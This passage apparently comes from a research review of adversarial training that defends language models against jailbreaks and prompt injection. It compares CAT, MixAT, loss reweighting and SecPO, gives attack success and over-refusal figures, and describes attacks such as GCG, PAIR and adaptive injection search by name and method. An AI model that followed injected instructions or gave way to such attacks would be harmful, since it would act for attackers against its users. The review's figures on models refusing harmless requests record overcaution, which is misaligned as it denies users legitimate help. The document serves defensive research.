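The penalty may not be the cause of the improvement on Vicuna. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in plain CAT but only 0.1 in the version with the penalty, and a lower weight should preserve usefulness by itself. The size of β also made little difference, with Vicuna's win rate at 59.0% for β = 0.2 and 59.7% for β = 1. Fu and Wang suggest that the optimiser, AdamW, cancels the effect of β by rescaling gradients. But AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so this explanation works only where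 the penalty dominates. Running plain CAT with a weight of 0.1 would show whether the penalty caused the improvement.

The penalty added between 9% and 36% to training time, which was still under 20 minutes per model.

The table also shows that CAT can make a model less useful. Mistral's win rate fell from 91.0% to 15.8%, even though Fu and Wang had relaxed the two loss thresholds to preserve usefulness. With the original thresholds it was 12.1%. The attack figures are averages over five answers to each prompt, but an attacker needs only one harmful answer. After CAT, 12.6% of Vicuna's answers under GCG were harmful, but 31% of the requests got at least one harmful answer in five tries.

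### Perturbing paraphrased requests

A paraphrase usually lies far outside the ball around the original request, which may be why CAT protects poorly against rewriting. In half of the training batches, Dékány and colleagues' method, MixAT, therefore replaces each harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase written by another model, then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings as CAT does.

Each model was tested with plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, and a request counted as broken if any of these seven attempts succeeded. The table also gives the share of the XSTest benchmark's 250 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that each model answered.

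| Model | Broken: CAT | Paraphrases only | MixAT | Answered: original | CAT | MixAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 67.5% | 77.5% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 50.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 82.5% | 70.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 48.4% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92.5% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 52.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.5% | 100.0% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 42.0% | 47.2% |

Training on paraphrases or embedding perturbations alone gave little protection against an attacker who tries every attack. Combining the two gave much more, even against rewriting attacks absent from training. On Zephyr, PAIR's success rate was 55% after CAT and zero after MixAT. Alternating between unperturbed paraphrases and perturbed original requests was less effective than combining them, and attacks still succeeded on 22.5% of requests for Zephyr and 37.5% for Llama-3. Each model was tested on only 40 harmful requests,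 but most of the differences in the table are far too large to be due to chance.

Dékány and colleagues say MixAT has the best trade-off between robustness and usefulness, and its scores on multiple-choice tests are close to the original models'. But three of the four MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests and scored lower on MT-Bench than their CAT versions. On Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the MT-Bench score out of 100 was 85.3 for the original, 71.8 after CAT and 62.3 after MixAT.

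MixAT cost about $11 to train on Zephyr, compared with $20 for CAT, because it used fewer steps. Adding GCG attacks to a tenth of the training mix reduced the share of broken requests to 7.5% but raised the cost to about $80. When Dékány and colleagues generated all the attacks in advance against the original model, the share of broken requests roughly doubled, so the attacks need to be updated as the model changes.

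### More weight on the hardest examples

CAT averages the loss over all harmful examples, so a few that still break the model can get lost among many that no longer do. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the embedding attack unchanged and replace the average with

T log [ (1/n) Σᵢ exp(Lᵢ/T) ]

where Lᵢ is the adversarial loss on example i and n is the number of examples. The gradient then weights each example in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/T). If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 3, the last gets 79% of the weight at T = 1 and 38% at T = 10. The formula comes from minimising the worst average loss over all reweightings within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of equal weights. The training program can learn T or recompute it for each batch.

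On Mistral-7B, recomputing T reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 10.0% to 5.75% for CAT and from 44.1% to 20.6% for CAPO, with little change in usefulness. Other gains came with more refusals. On Zephyr, CAPO's attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. A version of Llama-3 that resisted all the attacks answered only 65% of those requests.

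The four attacks were plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and a search called AutoDAN. They did not include iterative rewriting attacks such as PAIR, which are CAT's main weakness in the other experiments. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to hard training examples doesn't guarantee robustness to very different attacks.

### Contrary evidence from prompt injection

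A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while working, such as a web page or an email. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tried embedding attacks while training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore such instructions, and found these attacks no better than fixed attack text.

They inserted ten extra embeddings into each injection and optimised them for five or ten steps to make the model follow the injection. The table shows the share of injections that succeeded on 9,160 test examples and the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

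| Where the extra embeddings went | Steps | Injections that succeeded | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fixed attack text) | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Random gaps | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| Random gaps | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| End of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| End of the injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

More steps increased security but lowered MMLU-Pro scores in all three positions. No version was as secure as training on fixed text, and the two that came closest lost about 8 and 21 points on MMLU-Pro.

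This test favours training on fixed text, because the test injections resemble those in the training data. When Chen and colleagues let an automatic search adapt its injections over as many as 800 attempts, the model trained on fixed text failed on 89.1% of examples. They report no such test for the six embedding versions, so it is unclear which kind of training better resists an adaptive attack. Their embedding method also differs from CAT because it adds new embeddings instead of shifting those of the text, and no norm ball limits how far they can move. The results are a reason not to assume that CAT carries over to prompt injection, but they are weaker evidence about jailbreaks.

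Chen and colleagues then trained on text injections, using a language model to search for strong ones against the current model. After training with the same loss as before, the adaptive search succeeded on 29.2% of examples, compared with 12.3% after training with a new loss. Training took 18 hours on 16 GPUs. They then reused the saved injections to train a model with 27 billion parameters, without a new search. This model failed on 13.3% of examples under the adaptive search, compared with 93.7% after training on fixed text. Embedding perturbations can't be reused in this way between models with different embedding tables, so when several models need the same training, text attacks may take less compute than they appear to.
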